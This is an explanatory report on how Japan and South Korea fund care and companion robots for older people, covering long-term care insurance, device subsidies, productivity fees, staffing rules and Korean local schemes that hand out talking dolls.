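# Companion and caregiving robots in South Korea and Japan: state support and the safeguards on emotional design

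## What are care and companion robots, and why do Japan and South Korea fund them?

Care robots are robots and sensor-based devices that help older or disabled people or their caregivers. The term covers machines that move someone out of bed, diapers that alert staff, and talking dolls. Companion robots are care robots used mainly for conversation, touch and company. Japan and South Korea both spend public money on care robots. In both countries, the number of very old people is growing fast, the care workforce cannot keep pace, and many people live alone.

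### What the devices do

Officials mostly sort the devices by task. Song Won-kyung, who runs assistive-technology research at South Korea's National Rehabilitation Center, lists nine fields in the Seoul Welfare Foundation's monthly *복지이슈 TODAY* (2025): toileting, eating, communication, transfer, pressure-sore prevention, mobility, bathing, monitoring and muscle support. Japan's list overlaps heavily with this one. *Japan Healthcare Caregiving Technologies*, a US International Trade Administration note for exporters, shows that Japan also includes functional training and dementia support, and combines monitoring and communication into a single field. Japan has officially called the whole group "care technology" since June 2024. Most of these fields involve physical help, monitoring or company.

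Care robots can take on some of the heavy physical work of care. One such task is transfer, which means moving a person between bed, wheelchair and toilet. The usual hoist lifts the person in a cloth sling. Song describes transfer robots that slide the person across horizontally without a sling, which should lower the risk of a fall and let one worker do the job alone. For bathing, the National Rehabilitation Center has a test bathroom with a robot that showers the user automatically, partly with mist. Toileting devices include a diaper or urine cup that sucks away waste and records the time, so that software can predict when the person will next go.

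Monitoring devices detect signs of trouble and alert someone. Some Korean care homes use mobile robots with cameras to patrol at night, and other systems detect when a resident falls or wanders off. The best-known companion robot is Paro, a robotic seal from Japan that people hold and stroke.

These categories overlap. Nam Il-sung, a professor at Sungkonghoe University writing in the same issue of the Seoul monthly, divides social robots into companion and assistive types, but concedes that academics have no settled definitions and that the functions are merging. For example, Nam classes the humanoid Pepper as "assistive", while another article in the issue describes it as a machine for interacting through talk and facial expression. The Korean doll Hyodol, Nam's example of a combined product, keeps its owner company and also gives medication reminders. A subsidy category or safety rule written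 for one function will therefore often apply to a product that has two or three.

Emotional design, also called affective design, refers to features of appearance, voice, touch and behaviour that a maker chooses to make the user feel attached to the device or cared for by it. Examples include a soft body, a child's voice and a request for a pat on the head. The term excludes features that serve other purposes, such as a fall sensor in the same device.

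### How long-term care insurance works

Long-term care insurance, a compulsory public scheme separate from health insurance, pays for most formal care for older people in both countries. Japan's scheme began in 2000 and South Korea's in July 2008. The Korean government's *제3차 장기요양기본계획(안)* (2023), its third five-year plan for the scheme, describes the purpose as making care a task for society instead of a burden on individuals and families.

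In Japan, everyone pays premiums for long-term care insurance from the age of 40. Premiums cover about half of the benefits and taxes cover the rest. People aged 65 or over can claim whatever the cause of their need, but those aged 40 to 64 can claim only for a listed age-related illness. Applicants go to their municipality, which sends an assessor and asks a doctor for an opinion. A review board then places each applicant at one of seven levels. These reviews take up a lot of the board's time. On 26 October 2026 the health ministry proposed using a simplified review for more renewals, by lowering the minimum length of the previous certificate from twelve months to six. The change would add 60,565 cases, according to *要介護認定の審査簡素化、対象拡大案* (春夏冬, 2026).

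Korea adds its premium to the national health insurance premium, so nearly everyone with an income pays in, and the state also contributes. People aged 65 and over, and younger people with conditions such as dementia or stroke, qualify if an assessment finds that they need help with daily life. The assessment grades their need, with grade 1 the most severe. Neither country uses a means test to decide who qualifies.

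The government sets a fee for each service that a care home or home-care agency provides, and the provider bills the insurer for most of it and the user for the rest. Care homes charge a daily rate that rises with the resident's assessed need, while home-care agencies charge per visit, depending on its type and length. In South Korea, care for a grade 1 care-home resident costs 2.79 million won for 30 days in 2026, of which the resident pays 20%, or about 560,000 won (홍, 2026, *요양비 18년 새 2.4배*). People on low incomes pay less, and everyone pays in full for items outside the scheme. Korean users pay 15% for home care. Users in Japan pay 10%, 20% or 30%, depending on income.

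The fee pays for care delivered, so a home that wants a transfer robot has to pay for it out of its own margin unless a grant or a special addition to the fee covers the price. About 40% of Japanese providers ran at a loss in a fiscal 2025 survey, a finding the health ministry took up in its plans for the 2027 fee revision, as 福祉新聞's *介護報酬改定で処遇改善の必要性明記* (2026) reported. In Korea, 89.1% of care homes with room for at least 80 residents told the Korea Development Institute (KDI), a state think tank, that care robots were necessary, but only 6.4% had any. EconoTimes' *South Korea Considers Eldercare Tech Jobs for Youth as Care Visa Uptake* (2026) adds that about half would consider them with help on the cost. The International Trade Administration puts uptake in Japan at roughly 30% for monitoring and communication devices and 0.5% for toileting aids.

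Long-term care insurance is under strain too in both countries. Japan's scheme cost a record 12.22 trillion yen in fiscal 2025, including users' shares, and 6.85 million people used it at least once, according to the welfare newspaper 福祉新聞's *介護費用が12兆円超* (2026). Korea's scheme has about 1.23 million recipients, according to 서울신문's *장기요양 18년, 성과 딛고 개혁으로* (2026), and 이데일리's *고령화에 장기요양 수급자 120만명* (2026) reports that its benefit costs rose by nearly 60% in five years. Korean premiums will rise by 5.78% in 2027, but the scheme will still have to draw on its reserves, according to 이데일리's *장기요양보험료 5.78% 올려도 '부족'* (2026). These pressures give both governments an interest in anything that provides more care for the same money.

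### Ageing, living alone and missing workers

Japan is the older of the two countries. Its Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare (MHLW) puts the population aged 65 and over at 36.53 million in 2025, or 29.6% of the total. The number should peak at 39.53 million in 2043, but the share should keep rising, to 37.9% in 2060, because the rest of the population is shrinking faster.

Demand for care depends mostly on the number of very old people. In the ministry's figures, 2.8% of Japanese people aged 65 to 69 are certified as needing care, compared with 47.2% of those aged 85 to 89 and 72.9% of those over 90. Demand can therefore rise steeply even when the number of pensioners is stable.

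South Korea's population began ageing later than Japan's but is ageing faster. The share of people aged 65 and over passed 20% in late 2024 (Jung, 2026, *Korea can lead in AI for older people, UN expert says*). In 2026 the country has 31.3 people of that age for every 100 of working age (15 to 64), and *Korea's dependency ratio to rise from OECD's lowest to highest by 2048* (Jun, 2026) reports a long-run projection of about 103. The number of Koreans aged 85 and over is expected to more than triple, from 1.13 million in March 2024 to 3.72 million by 2045, according to a report by a presidential committee on ageing, carried in KPL's *Republic of Korea expected to face shortage of 1 mln care workers*.

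The two countries' figures on living alone are hard to compare. The MHLW counts 8.16 million Japanese households in 2025 that consist of one person aged 65 or over, and expects 10.41 million in 2040. Arab News' *In aging South Korea, AI dolls care for the elderly* (2026) reports that around 42% of all South Korean households consist of one person of any age. It also reports more than 3,920 "lonely deaths" in 2024, the highest number since records began in 2017. In a lonely death, a person dies alone and nobody finds the body for an extended period. That count also includes younger people, though it has done much to shape policy for older people.

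Japan will need 2.72 million care staff by 2040 and will be 570,000 short, according to an estimate reported by the International Trade Administration. That implies a workforce of 2.15 million, roughly what Japan has now, so it would need to add about 570,000 workers to meet demand. If the workforce shrinks, the shortage will be larger.

KDI estimates that South Korea would need 990,000 more care workers by 2043 to keep the number of clients per worker at its 2023 level. The health ministry cites this figure as a projected shortage, but it depends on holding that ratio constant. KDI expects demand in 2043 to be more than 2.4 times that of 2023, while the supply of care workers peaks at 806,000 in 2034 and then falls, according to The Asia Business Daily's *KDI Focus, April Issue*. The gap is therefore larger than the projected peak workforce. By 2043, seven in ten care workers will be 60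 or older.

Korea seems unlikely to close a gap that size by recruiting, and nobody in the government appears to be planning on it. Even a nearer target looks hard to meet. *South Korea may need foreign workers to fill 110,000 elderly care jobs* (The Star, 2026) reports that those jobs need filling by 2028, but the country had only 6,400 foreign care workers in 2023. Given how KDI calculated its figure of 990,000, robots would lower it only if they let each worker safely look after more people, however many robots the state buys.

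### Two reasons to pay for a robot

The first reason both governments give, and the main one, is to save labour. In *Eldercare workforce*, the KDI study behind the Korean projection, Kwon (2026) recommends that Korea deploy care robots "to raise labor productivity in the sector", alongside better jobs and new visas for foreign workers. Japan's 2026 white paper on health and labour describes the staff shortage as especially severe in care, forecasts that labour shortages in general will deepen by 2040, and relies on AI and other information technology to raise productivity, according to 福祉新聞's *介護・障害福祉の生産性向上が重要* (2026). Japan's programmes have concentrated on nursing homes, according to *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality*, from Stanford's Asia-Pacific research centre (APARC).

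The other reason for funding the robots is to reduce isolation. Nam traces Korea's use of social robots to public alarm over older people dying alone. National and local governments had set up services in response, but some older people refused the surveys meant to find them, or avoided visiting services because they felt like a burden. Robots seemed like a way to reach them. When the pandemic stopped face-to-face visits, use of the robots rose sharply. In this account, robots were first meant for people whom care workers weren't reaching, so there were few working hours to save.

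Isolation is a much smaller part of Japan's stated aims for care technology. The International Trade Administration lists those aims as better care, less burden on staff and more independence for older people. The list does not mention loneliness, and companionship is grouped with monitoring in a single field.

The two reasons lead governments to different devices. A government that wants to save labour will consider transfer robots, diaper sensors and night monitoring, and will put most of them in care homes, where one machine can serve many residents. If it is worried about isolation, it will put a talking device in the home of someone who lives alone.

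Labour-saving devices and companion robots also need different tests. Sensible measures for a labour-saving device are staff minutes per resident, back injuries, how long workers stay in the job, and how many residents one worker can look after without the care getting worse. For a companion robot, they are loneliness, depression, contact with other people, and perhaps whether someone notices in time when a person falls ill. A good result on one test is very weak evidence of a good result on the other. A doll could lift an old woman's mood without saving any staff time. It could even add to the staff's work, since one of Nam's conditions for any benefit is that committed staff keep teaching people how to use the robot. And a sensor that spares a night worker twenty unnecessary checks may leave the resident seeing fewer people.

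Official statements tend not to distinguish care robots from companion robots. Under the Korean government's October 2025 plans for care technology, machines would fill the staffing gap and free workers to concentrate on "emotional care", according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI to Lead Elderly Care in Super-Aged Society*. A year later the health minister, Jeong Eun-kyeong, presented a road map for AI in welfare and said that AI would take on "simple and repetitive tasks", as Hwang (2026) reports in *Korea plans round-the-clock AI eldercare from 2028*. That description fits a smart diaper much better than a companion robot, because telling a lonely person that she is loved is the kind of emotional care that the earlier plan left to people. The ministry could answer that the robot talks during hours when no worker would have come anyway, and the road map similarly justifies home monitoring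 as cover for the gaps between visits. Nam accepts robots as one part of care on similar grounds, but warns agencies against cutting face-to-face services in the expectation that a robot will replace a person's social network.

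## How does Japan pay for care robots?

Two Japanese ministries keep a list of the kinds of care robot they want. Manufacturers can get grants to develop these devices, care providers can get subsidies to buy them, and care homes that use certain devices can charge slightly higher insurance fees. All of these payments go to organisations, so an older person living alone who wants a companion robot cannot apply for them.

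### The priority list

The MHLW and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) drew up the first version of the list in 2012. In July of that year, the cabinet adopted a national revival strategy that called for robots to help in care and to become a new industry, according to the Japan Research Institute, a consultancy that later studied the list for the government. The ministries revised the list in 2014, 2017 and June 2024, according to METI's *Priority Fields in the Use of Robot Technology for Long-term Care Revised* (2024).

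The 2024 revision, which introduced the term "care technology", added three fields: functional training (exercises that maintain movement and everyday skills), eating and nutrition, and support for people with dementia. The six older fields are transfer, mobility, toileting, bathing, monitoring and communication, and care-work support, which is mostly software. The nine fields contain 16 narrower items, and the ministries have used the new list since April 2025. The two ministries explained that the list should be based on the needs of care sites rather than on the technology, and that devices should be useful in both private homes and care homes.

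Each item has a definition, some of them very specific. An outdoor walking aid, for example, must have at least four wheels, weigh no more than 30 kg, and have a motor that pushes uphill and brakes downhill. Companion robots come under "communication", one of three items in the monitoring and communication field. Under the MHLW's definition, a communication device must exchange information both ways with older people to get them communicating more, and so support their independence and social life. It must also recognise the person's speech, face or presence, make some judgement from that, and pass information to the person, the family or care staff with due regard for privacy. A device earns extra points if its data help staff decide what care to give, or if it feeds the data into care records.

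A robot could meet this definition by being good company, since conversation is a two-way exchange. But the extra points are all for sending data to staff. A soft robot that responds to stroking but doesn't send data to anyone might not qualify at all. The definition includes no incentive to make a robot lovable and no limit on how lovable it can be.

The new dementia item may be a second route. It covers devices that make daily life easier for people with cognitive decline, and systems that collect information such as facial expressions so that staff can adapt care to each person. It also focuses on independence and data, but a companion robot with the right sensors might qualify.

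### Development grants

METI subsidizes development through the Japan Agency for Medical Research and Development. The subsidy covers a third of costs for large companies and two thirds for smaller ones, up to 28.6 million yen a year for at most three years, according to METI slides from June 2026. The budget line for fiscal 2026, which began in April, is 2.5 billion yen and also covers medical devices.

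The agency has backed 128 care-technology projects, and 35 of them (27%) have led to products in use, a little below METI's target of 30%. The three awards for fiscal 2025 went to an AI system that monitors swallowing, a mixed-reality system for physical and cognitive training, and a bed that helps with transfers, none of which is a companion robot.

METI is also funding work on how to measure the effects of care technology, so that care homes have some basis for deciding what to buy. The work will give makers of monitoring sensors an agreed way to show that their products help. It also covers care-work software but not companion robots, whose makers will have to find their own way to show a benefit.

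The MHLW handles most of the testing. It supports eight "living labs", where developers can get advice and try out prototypes. By May 2025, about 1,200 care establishments had agreed to host larger trials. The ministry also runs an office that helps start-ups with finance, intellectual property and sales.

Grants can bring a device to market but can't create many buyers. According to METI's slides, Japan's care-robot market was only about 2.2 billion yen in fiscal 2021, compared with 1.6 trillion yen in fiscal 2023 for the much wider market in assistive products, including wheelchairs and care beds. Sales that low give manufacturers good reason to design whatever the purchase subsidies will cover.

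### Purchase subsidies through the prefectures

The MHLW spends far more on helping care providers buy devices. Its main programme has 22 billion yen (about $130 million) from the fiscal 2025 supplementary budget, which prefectures are spending in fiscal 2026. Some of that pays for management advice and for small providers to share services, rather than for devices.

The public purse covers four fifths of the price and the provider pays the rest. A year earlier the provider's share was a quarter. The MHLW's subsidy rules of April 2026 set these ceilings:

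| What the provider buys | Most it can receive |
|---|---|
| Transfer or bathing device, or intercoms | 1 million yen per device |
| Most other devices, including monitoring and communication | 300,000 yen per device |
| Care software | usually 1 million to 2.5 million yen, depending on staff numbers |
| A package of linked technologies | 4 million to 10 million yen, as the prefecture decides |
| Outside advice on reorganising work | 480,000 yen |

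For an expensive device, the ceiling matters more than the rate. 千葉県 (Chiba prefecture) gives the example of a nursing home that buys 20 mobility aids at 600,000 yen each. Four fifths of the price would be 480,000 yen, but the ceiling is 300,000 per device, so the home receives 6 million yen and pays the other 6 million itself. The same ceiling applies to communication devices in 石川県 (Ishikawa prefecture)'s table for applicants. A home that bought a communication robot for 500,000 yen would pay 200,000 yen of its own money. It would pay the same amount for a transfer machine that cost a million yen, because the subsidy would cover the full four fifths.

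Prefectures can also limit the total they pay. Chiba pays at most 7.5 million yen and covers only enough devices for half the home's residents. Ishikawa pays at most 4 million yen per establishment.

A second subsidy comes from a permanent fund for regional medical and nursing care. The fund has 8.6 billion yen for the care workforce in fiscal 2026, and an unspecified part of that goes to care technology. It pays at least three quarters of the price if the provider meets certain conditions and at least half otherwise, according to MHLW slides from June 2026. A provider cannot claim both subsidies for the same purchase.

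Providers check an online catalogue to see which devices qualify. The Association for Technical Aids, a public-interest foundation, has run the catalogue's care-technology section since January 2025. Manufacturers apply and pay a small registration fee, and a committee of outside experts decides which products to list. Prefectures may also accept an unlisted device if they judge it equivalent to a listed one.

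The MHLW requires providers that receive the money to write a plan for improving their work, get advice or training, declare that they follow basic information-security measures, and report results for three years. If the technology improves a provider's finances, the provider must pass some of the gain on to staff in wages. Care homes must also set up a committee on safety and workload, which the insurance rules already require.

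The condition that matters most for companion robots is that prefectures must give priority to monitoring devices, intercoms and care software, because the MHLW says these three have proven savings in working time. In its trials, monitoring sensors in 38 care homes saved each night worker an average of 17 minutes of direct care and patrols, and software in nine homes saved about six minutes of record-keeping per shift. The trials were small and the savings modest, but the ministry has no comparable figure for talking robots. When a prefecture has more applications than money, a home that wants a talking robot will probably have to wait behind a home that wants sensors.

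### The productivity fee

Subsidies help with buying the robots, but training staff, maintaining the devices and changing how the home works bring continuing costs. To help with these, the government added a "productivity promotion" supplement to insurance fees in 2024. The supplement has two tiers and is open to care homes, short-stay services and some other residential services.

For the lower tier, a home must use at least one of the same three technologies: monitoring devices, intercoms or care-record software. Its committee must meet at least every three months, and the home must keep working through official productivity guidelines. Once a year it must send the MHLW data on overtime, paid leave and residents' quality of life, which it can measure with the WHO-5, a five-question well-being test.

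The higher tier requires all three technologies. The home must also divide work sensibly between its staff, for example by giving bed-making or serving to assistants, and report on workers' psychological strain and how they spend their time. Above all, it must show an improvement by comparing data from before the technology arrived with data from after at least three months of use.

The higher tier pays 100 units per resident per month and the lower tier pays 10. A unit is worth about 10 yen, or somewhat more in expensive areas. A home with 100 residents therefore gets:

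- higher tier: 100 residents × 100 units × 10 yen = 100,000 yen a month, or 1.2 million yen a year
- lower tier: 100 residents × 10 units × 10 yen = 10,000 yen a month, or 120,000 yen a year

Residents pay part of this, as they do with any fee. The higher tier adds about 100 yen a month to the bill of a resident who pays 10% of the cost of care.

These sums are small compared with the price of the equipment. If the same home bought 50 bed sensors at 200,000 yen each under Chiba's rules, the bill would be 10 million yen. The subsidy would be capped at 7.5 million yen, leaving the home to pay 2.5 million. At 120,000 yen a year, the lower tier would take more than 20 years to cover that. The higher tier pays ten times as much, but the home would first have to buy intercoms and software and prove that they had worked. Given these requirements, it's not surprising that only 2.48% of services were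 claiming the higher tier in May 2025, compared with 21.81% for the lower one.

In June 2026, the government left the productivity fee unchanged but made it a way to qualify for a much larger payment. The change was part of an interim revision, described in an MHLW paper from January 2026, that raised fees by 2.03% overall, a year ahead of the regular revision due in 2027. The revision dealt only with staff pay and the cost of meals, so the productivity fee's rates are still 100 units and 10 units, as the ministry's June slides confirm.

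Care homes receive a separate wage supplement, calculated as a percentage of their other fees, which they must spend on pay. The MHLW's summary of the revision shows a new, higher rate for homes that receive either tier of the productivity fee or promise to obtain it. Homes in an officially recognised group of cooperating welfare bodies also qualify. The top rate for special nursing homes, the main type of public-interest care home for people with heavy needs, is 17.6% with the productivity fee and 16.3% without it.

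If the home with 100 residents earns 30 million yen a month in other fees, that difference of 1.3 percentage points is worth 390,000 yen a month. The lower tier brings in only 10,000 yen directly, so 39 times as much money now depends on qualifying for it. The home can't keep the extra money, but it can offer better wages than a neighbour that has no sensors or software, which is a strong reason to apply when workers are this scarce. The government aimed to give each care worker at qualifying providers an extra 7,000 yen a month.

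Some evidence suggests that conditions of this kind work. For home-visit and day services, the equivalent condition is joining an online system for exchanging care plans. The share that had joined rose from 10.2% in December 2025, when the government began to publicise a wage subsidy that depended on joining, to 45.1% by the end of May 2026. Uptake of the productivity fee among care homes has probably risen too, but the latest published figures predate the change.

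### The committee and the relaxed staffing rule

Since 2024, the operating standards have required every care home and similar service to have this committee, with a three-year grace period that ends in spring 2027. The committee looks for ways to keep residents safe, maintain the quality of care and reduce the burden on staff. A home that wants the productivity fee or the purchase subsidy has to set one up without waiting for the deadline.

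The committee also controls access to the most contentious part of the 2024 reform, which lets some homes employ fewer people. The rule applies to "specified facilities", mostly private residential homes that provide care. They normally need the equivalent of one full-time care worker or nurse for every three residents who need care. A home that makes advanced use of technology may have 0.9 for every three. For 100 such residents, the minimum falls from 34 full-time posts to 30.6.

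To get permission, a home must use several technologies and try the new arrangement for at least three months with its normal staff. The committee, which must include staff who provide care, then has to confirm from data that the quality of care has not declined and that the burden on staff has eased. The home submits the data to its licensing authority. The home must also have workers living nearby who can come in an emergency, regular equipment checks for faults, proper breaks, and in-person visits to residents who need them.

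The rule has limited immediate effect because most homes already employ more people than the law requires. The average specified facility has one worker for every 2.6 residents, or about 38 per 100, so lowering a minimum of 34 makes no difference to a home that needs 38. The reform matters more as a sign of the government's long-term aims. The government's performance targets include a 33.2% change in care-home staffing ratios between 2023 and 2040, and they also cover special nursing homes and rehabilitation homes. If that means a third more residents per worker, the average special nursing home would go from 2 residents per worker to nearly 2.7.

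The subsidies, the fee and the staffing rule all serve that target. A companion robot contributes to it only if the robot replaces time staff would have spent talking to residents.

### How much reaches companion robots?

The MHLW's adoption figures give the best indication of where the money goes. Its fiscal 2025 survey asked establishments which kinds of technology they had introduced. The last column shows the equivalent fiscal 2022 results, from an earlier MHLW overview.

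| Technology | Care homes and short-stay services, 2025 | Day services, 2025 | Home-visit services, 2025 | Fiscal 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care-work support (mostly software) | 56.4% | 36.7% | 29.2% | 10.2% |
| Monitoring | 47.2% | 2.5% | 3.1% | 30.0% (with communication) |
| Bathing | 26.2% | 14.7% | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Intercoms and similar | 22.3% | 9.3% | 15.0% | – |
| Transfer | 15.8% | 1.8% | 2.4% | 9.7% |
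| Eating and nutrition | 9.6% | 3.3% | 0.3% | – |
| Functional training | 6.1% | 10.7% | 0.8% | – |
| Mobility | 4.4% | 1.7% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| **Communication** | **2.9%** | **1.5%** | **0.7%** | (with monitoring) |
| Toileting | 2.2% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Dementia support | 1.3% | 0.5% | 0.3% | – |

Software and sensors are far more common than any other type of care technology. In a sample of 2,565 care homes and short-stay services, about 74 (2.9%) had a communication device, while about 1,200 had monitoring equipment. The earlier survey's figure of 30% combined monitoring and communication, so it almost certainly reflects the use of bed sensors rather than the popularity of companion robots in Japanese care homes.

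The ministries rewrote the definition of care-work support in 2024, and a broader category may account for part of the growth in software. The figures also count establishments, not devices or spending, so a home with one talking robot counts the same as a home with one in every room. Neither problem is likely to change the ranking much.

Physical robots are not widely used either. Toileting devices are still rare after more than a decade of official support, and fewer than one care home in six has a transfer aid, even though transfer aids have the highest subsidy ceiling. Most of what Japan now subsidises as care technology is not a robot in the ordinary sense.

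The gap is widest in people's homes. Only 0.7% of home-visit services, which reach older people who live alone, have a communication device. The ministries said in 2024 that technology should be used in homes as well as institutions, but for home-visit services they mainly promote record software and the exchange of care plans.

One Tokyo scheme does pay for conversation. Under *令和８年度 介護現場におけるDX・タスクシェア促進事業*, the metropolitan government covers three quarters of the cost of robots that take over part of the staff's communication with residents, up to 2.4 million yen for each of 50 care homes. It offers another 300,000 yen per home for arrangements that involve older people and others in the work. The scheme is meant for "avatar" robots, which a person elsewhere controls and speaks through, so the resident is still talking to a human being. Its purpose is again to share out tasks and lighten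 the load on care workers. Even if every home received the full amount, the scheme would cost 135 million yen, or about 0.6% of the national programme's 22 billion.

The Japanese state includes companion robots on its priority list and allows subsidies for them, but spends very little on them. A manufacturer could try to improve its robot's chances of a subsidy by adding a fall sensor or a link to care records and selling the robot as a monitoring device. The subsidy ceiling would be the same, but the robot would get priority for funding and might also count towards the productivity fee.

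### The 2026 robot strategy

In March 2026 the government adopted a much larger plan for robots across the economy, which it amended in May. The Cabinet Secretariat's outline of the strategy sets a goal of 10 million AI robots at work in Japan by 2040, in 18 fields that include care, but gives no separate figure for care robots. *AIロボティクス戦略とロードマップについて* (経済産業省, 2026), METI's April summary, already included care among its 16 fields. The May version added medical care and a single field for food service and food manufacturing.

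METI has commissioned a 380 billion yen project for this fiscal year from the company Noetra and a national research institute to build an AI model that can control robots. That is 17 times the care-technology subsidy, though none of it buys devices for care homes. *Japan Wants 10 Million AI Robots Operating by 2040* (Ticong, 2026) reports that support could reach 1 trillion yen over five years. Care is included in the plan partly as a source of data. In TechRadar's *Japan reveals new Noetra plan to flood the country*, the industry minister, Ryosei Akazawa, names elderly care among the sectors whose accumulated data should give Japan an advantage over its competitors. It is therefore important what residents have agreed to let machines record.

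The strategy starts with eight tasks that many industries share, such as inspection, carrying goods, cleaning and welding. Most involve patrolling or moving things, which today's robots can do with fairly simple judgement. A roadmap in the MHLW's June slides applies this approach to care. In the next few years, the ministry expects robots to serve and clear meals, clean rooms and record care data. From around 2030, it hopes for machines that can lift and reposition people, change diapers, wash and dress residents, and help them eat. The roadmap does not list conversation or company as tasks in either period.

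Even the early tasks are some way off. At Tokyo's big care-equipment fair in October 2026, the developer Enactic showed a robot that folded a T-shirt, put it in a bag and closed the zip, but a staff member was operating it remotely, according to 서 (2026), in *'세탁물 정리하는 로봇, 삼킴 살피는 AI' 日 돌봄 해법은[르포]*. Enactic is still developing and testing the robot. Sensors were further along. One exhibitor, Plimes, won one of METI's fiscal 2025 development grants for its swallowing monitor.

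The government also plans a certification scheme for robot safety, privacy and security. In the outline, it commits only to considering one, but 内閣官房's *AIロボティクス戦略に基づく主要政策パッケージ*, a policy package based on the strategy, ties public support to certification. If the government carries that out, a robot may need a certificate before a care home can get help to buy it.

According to the roadmap, a more basic obstacle to sales is that care fees are fixed, so a home cannot pass on the cost of a robot. Robots that can lift or wash a person will presumably cost much more than bed sensors, and the current ceilings would cover only a small part of the price. The MHLW is running trials this year to collect evidence for the next fee revision, including tests of transfer and bathing devices and of AI in home-visit and day services.

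## How does South Korea pay for care robots?

South Korean cities, counties and provinces give companion robots to older people, mostly those who live alone, and national ministries often pay much of the cost. In Japan, by contrast, the money goes to care providers and mostly buys sensors and software. A separate Korean research programme covers robots for physical care. In October 2026 the government announced a plan to pay for care technology through long-term care insurance and vouchers.

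### How local governments get the robots

구 (2026) reports in *7살 손주 '효돌이'로 돌봄 주고받는 쌍방향 소통* that Hyodol's maker began its first pilots in 2019, in the Seoul district of Yeongdeungpo and the nearby city of Goyang. Some of the early public money for companion robots came from industrial policy. In June 2020 the Korea Institute for Robot Industry Advancement (KIRIA), an agency of the industry ministry, chose another Seoul district, Mapo, for a programme that supplied robots to vulnerable groups. Park reported in *It's Time for Your Medicine, Elderly* that Mapo ordered 400 talking stuffed dolls modelled on the district's mascot and planned to start distributing them that December. The dolls could handle 1.2 million conversational exchanges, give medication reminders, detect whether the user was moving about and read out news from the district office.

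구's companion article, *'말벗 AI'에 의존하는 노인들*, links the Mapo trial to Chorong-i, a stuffed doll that now competes with Hyodol. It dates the trial to 2019, but the district's announcement makes 2020 more likely.

KIRIA still funds pilots. In 2025 it chose a consortium of Samsung's construction business, a Samsung retirement community and the manufacturer Robocare to test a home companion robot from September to December, according to The Korea Times (2025). The test homes were in two Seoul apartment complexes and the retirement community. The aim was probably to develop a private market, since poor people living alone are unlikely to live in these places.

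Local governments now have several other sources of robots. The science ministry's Smart Village programme, which pays for digital services in local communities, funded South Jeolla province's Hyodols. It also funded 200 Chorong-i dolls in the rural county of Danyang, according to 장 (2026) in *단양군, AI 돌봄로봇으로 어르신 돌봄 안전망 넓힌다*. Cheongju got 100 Chorong-i dolls through a national procurement agency scheme in which public bodies try out innovative products. The city lends the dolls to people with dementia, according to 안 (2026) in *약 챙기고 말벗까지*.

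Some of the money is private. 이데일리's *새마을금고, 인구감소지역 독거노인 위해 AI 반려로봇 200대 지원* (2026) describes a credit cooperative group's gift of 200 companion robots to older people living alone in areas with falling populations. Cities that already have dolls are also ordering more. Taebaek, a small city in the mountains of Gangwon, plans to add another batch twice as large as the number it already has, according to 함's *AI 반려인형, 태백 돌봄 어르신 친구이자 비서* (2026).

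Because there are so many buyers, people with similar needs can get different machines. Inquirer's *Can AI robots replace family?* (2026) describes a woman who received a Chorong-i from a welfare centre in Seoul's Gangnam district and a man who received a Dasom, a small robot with a screen, from another centre in the same district.

The National Assembly Research Service, which advises South Korea's parliament, counted 81 local governments running their own AI care-robot schemes in March 2026. Many of these schemes mainly use AI speakers, which are cheap and easy to distribute, according to 헤럴드경제's *기기만 보급하면 끝?* (2026). The research service found that officials had paid too little attention to each user's health and physical or mental abilities when choosing a device.

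### Who gets a robot, and who answers its alerts?

Each scheme has its own criteria for choosing recipients. Mapo offered its dolls to older people with depression, chronic illness or dementia, or to their caregivers. South Jeolla chose withdrawn and depressed people who already received its visiting service for older people, and considered their illnesses and cognitive ability. Sometimes a single professional recommends a robot. Arab News reported that a nurse in Yongin, south of Seoul, recommended a Hyodol to a 78-year-old woman who had become severely depressed after back surgery.

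South Jeolla picks robot recipients only from its visiting service's clients, so it will miss the isolated people who avoid such services. Nam says the robots were meant to reach these people.

South Jeolla province hired a public body, the Jeonnam Social Service Institute, to run its doll scheme. Hyodol's maker, which won the supply contract, was to train local officials, social workers and the support workers who visit people at home. Presumably the support workers set up most of the dolls, since they already know the users. Setup is fairly simple because the doll uses the mobile phone network, so the home doesn't need an internet connection.

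Kim Ji-hee, who runs the company, described the alert system at a Seoul National University symposium in December 2025. If the user calls out "save me", the doll connects to 119, the emergency number, or to a care team. A radar sensor detects falls and movement, and relatives and managers can check on the user through an app, according to the university's summary, *초고령사회 AI4AIP 생태계 구축* (2026). Semafor's *ChatGPT-powered dolls are becoming caregivers in South Korea* (2025) adds that the doll sends care workers reports on which clients may need help.

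In Daejeon, a control centre receives the alerts. The city gave 1,000 older people living alone a doll called Kumdori, also modelled on a local mascot. The Korea Times reported that in August 2025 a woman in her 70s told her doll that she wanted to end her life and asked for help. The doll alerted the control centre, and staff there called the police. Officers went to her home and helped her reach a hospital.

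That alert led to help because someone was on duty to receive it and knew whom to call. Other places may not have such an arrangement. The National Assembly researchers found that some local governments did not check whether people were using their devices, and some did not track repairs or returns after a scheme ended. They want every scheme to specify in advance which alerts require a phone call, a home visit, medical care or an emergency response, and who is responsible for each. They also want local officials to confirm afterwards that the person got help.

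A municipality that buys 200 dolls for isolated people also has to pay staff to deal with the alerts they send, some of them false.

### What South Jeolla paid

South Jeolla's scheme had a budget of 3 billion won over three years, ending in 2025. The national government provided 2.4 billion won and the province 600 million, according to Asia Economy's *Jeonnam Province Monitors Elderly Health Using Companion Robots*. This paid for 1,100 dolls, 50 for each of the province's 22 cities and counties. The cost per person was therefore:

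- in total: 3 billion won ÷ 1,100 people = about 2.7 million won
- to the province: 600 million won ÷ 1,100 people = about 545,000 won

The province did not announce a unit price. Some accounts put the price of a Hyodol at about 1.6 million won, though the origin of that figure is unclear. If it is right, the dolls cost 1.76 billion won, which leaves 1.24 billion won, or about 1.1 million won per person. The remainder may cover mobile data, monitoring software, training, repairs and the Social Service Institute's costs. Over three years that is about 31,000 won per person per month, which doesn't seem excessive. The monthly figure would be higher for people who received their dolls late in the programme.

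Repairs can leave users without their robots for weeks. One user in Seoul told the Korea Herald, in an article republished by the Inquirer, that he had waited a month for his Hyodol to come back.

In the year of the announcement, the province's visiting service had a budget of 77.6 billion won for about 57,000 older people living alone, or about 1.36 million won each. The doll scheme cost about two thirds as much, at about 910,000 won per person per year if the 3 billion won is spread evenly over three years. The people who got dolls were already receiving visits, so the doll was an extra cost. It would save the province money only if workers then visited less often, which Nam warns against.

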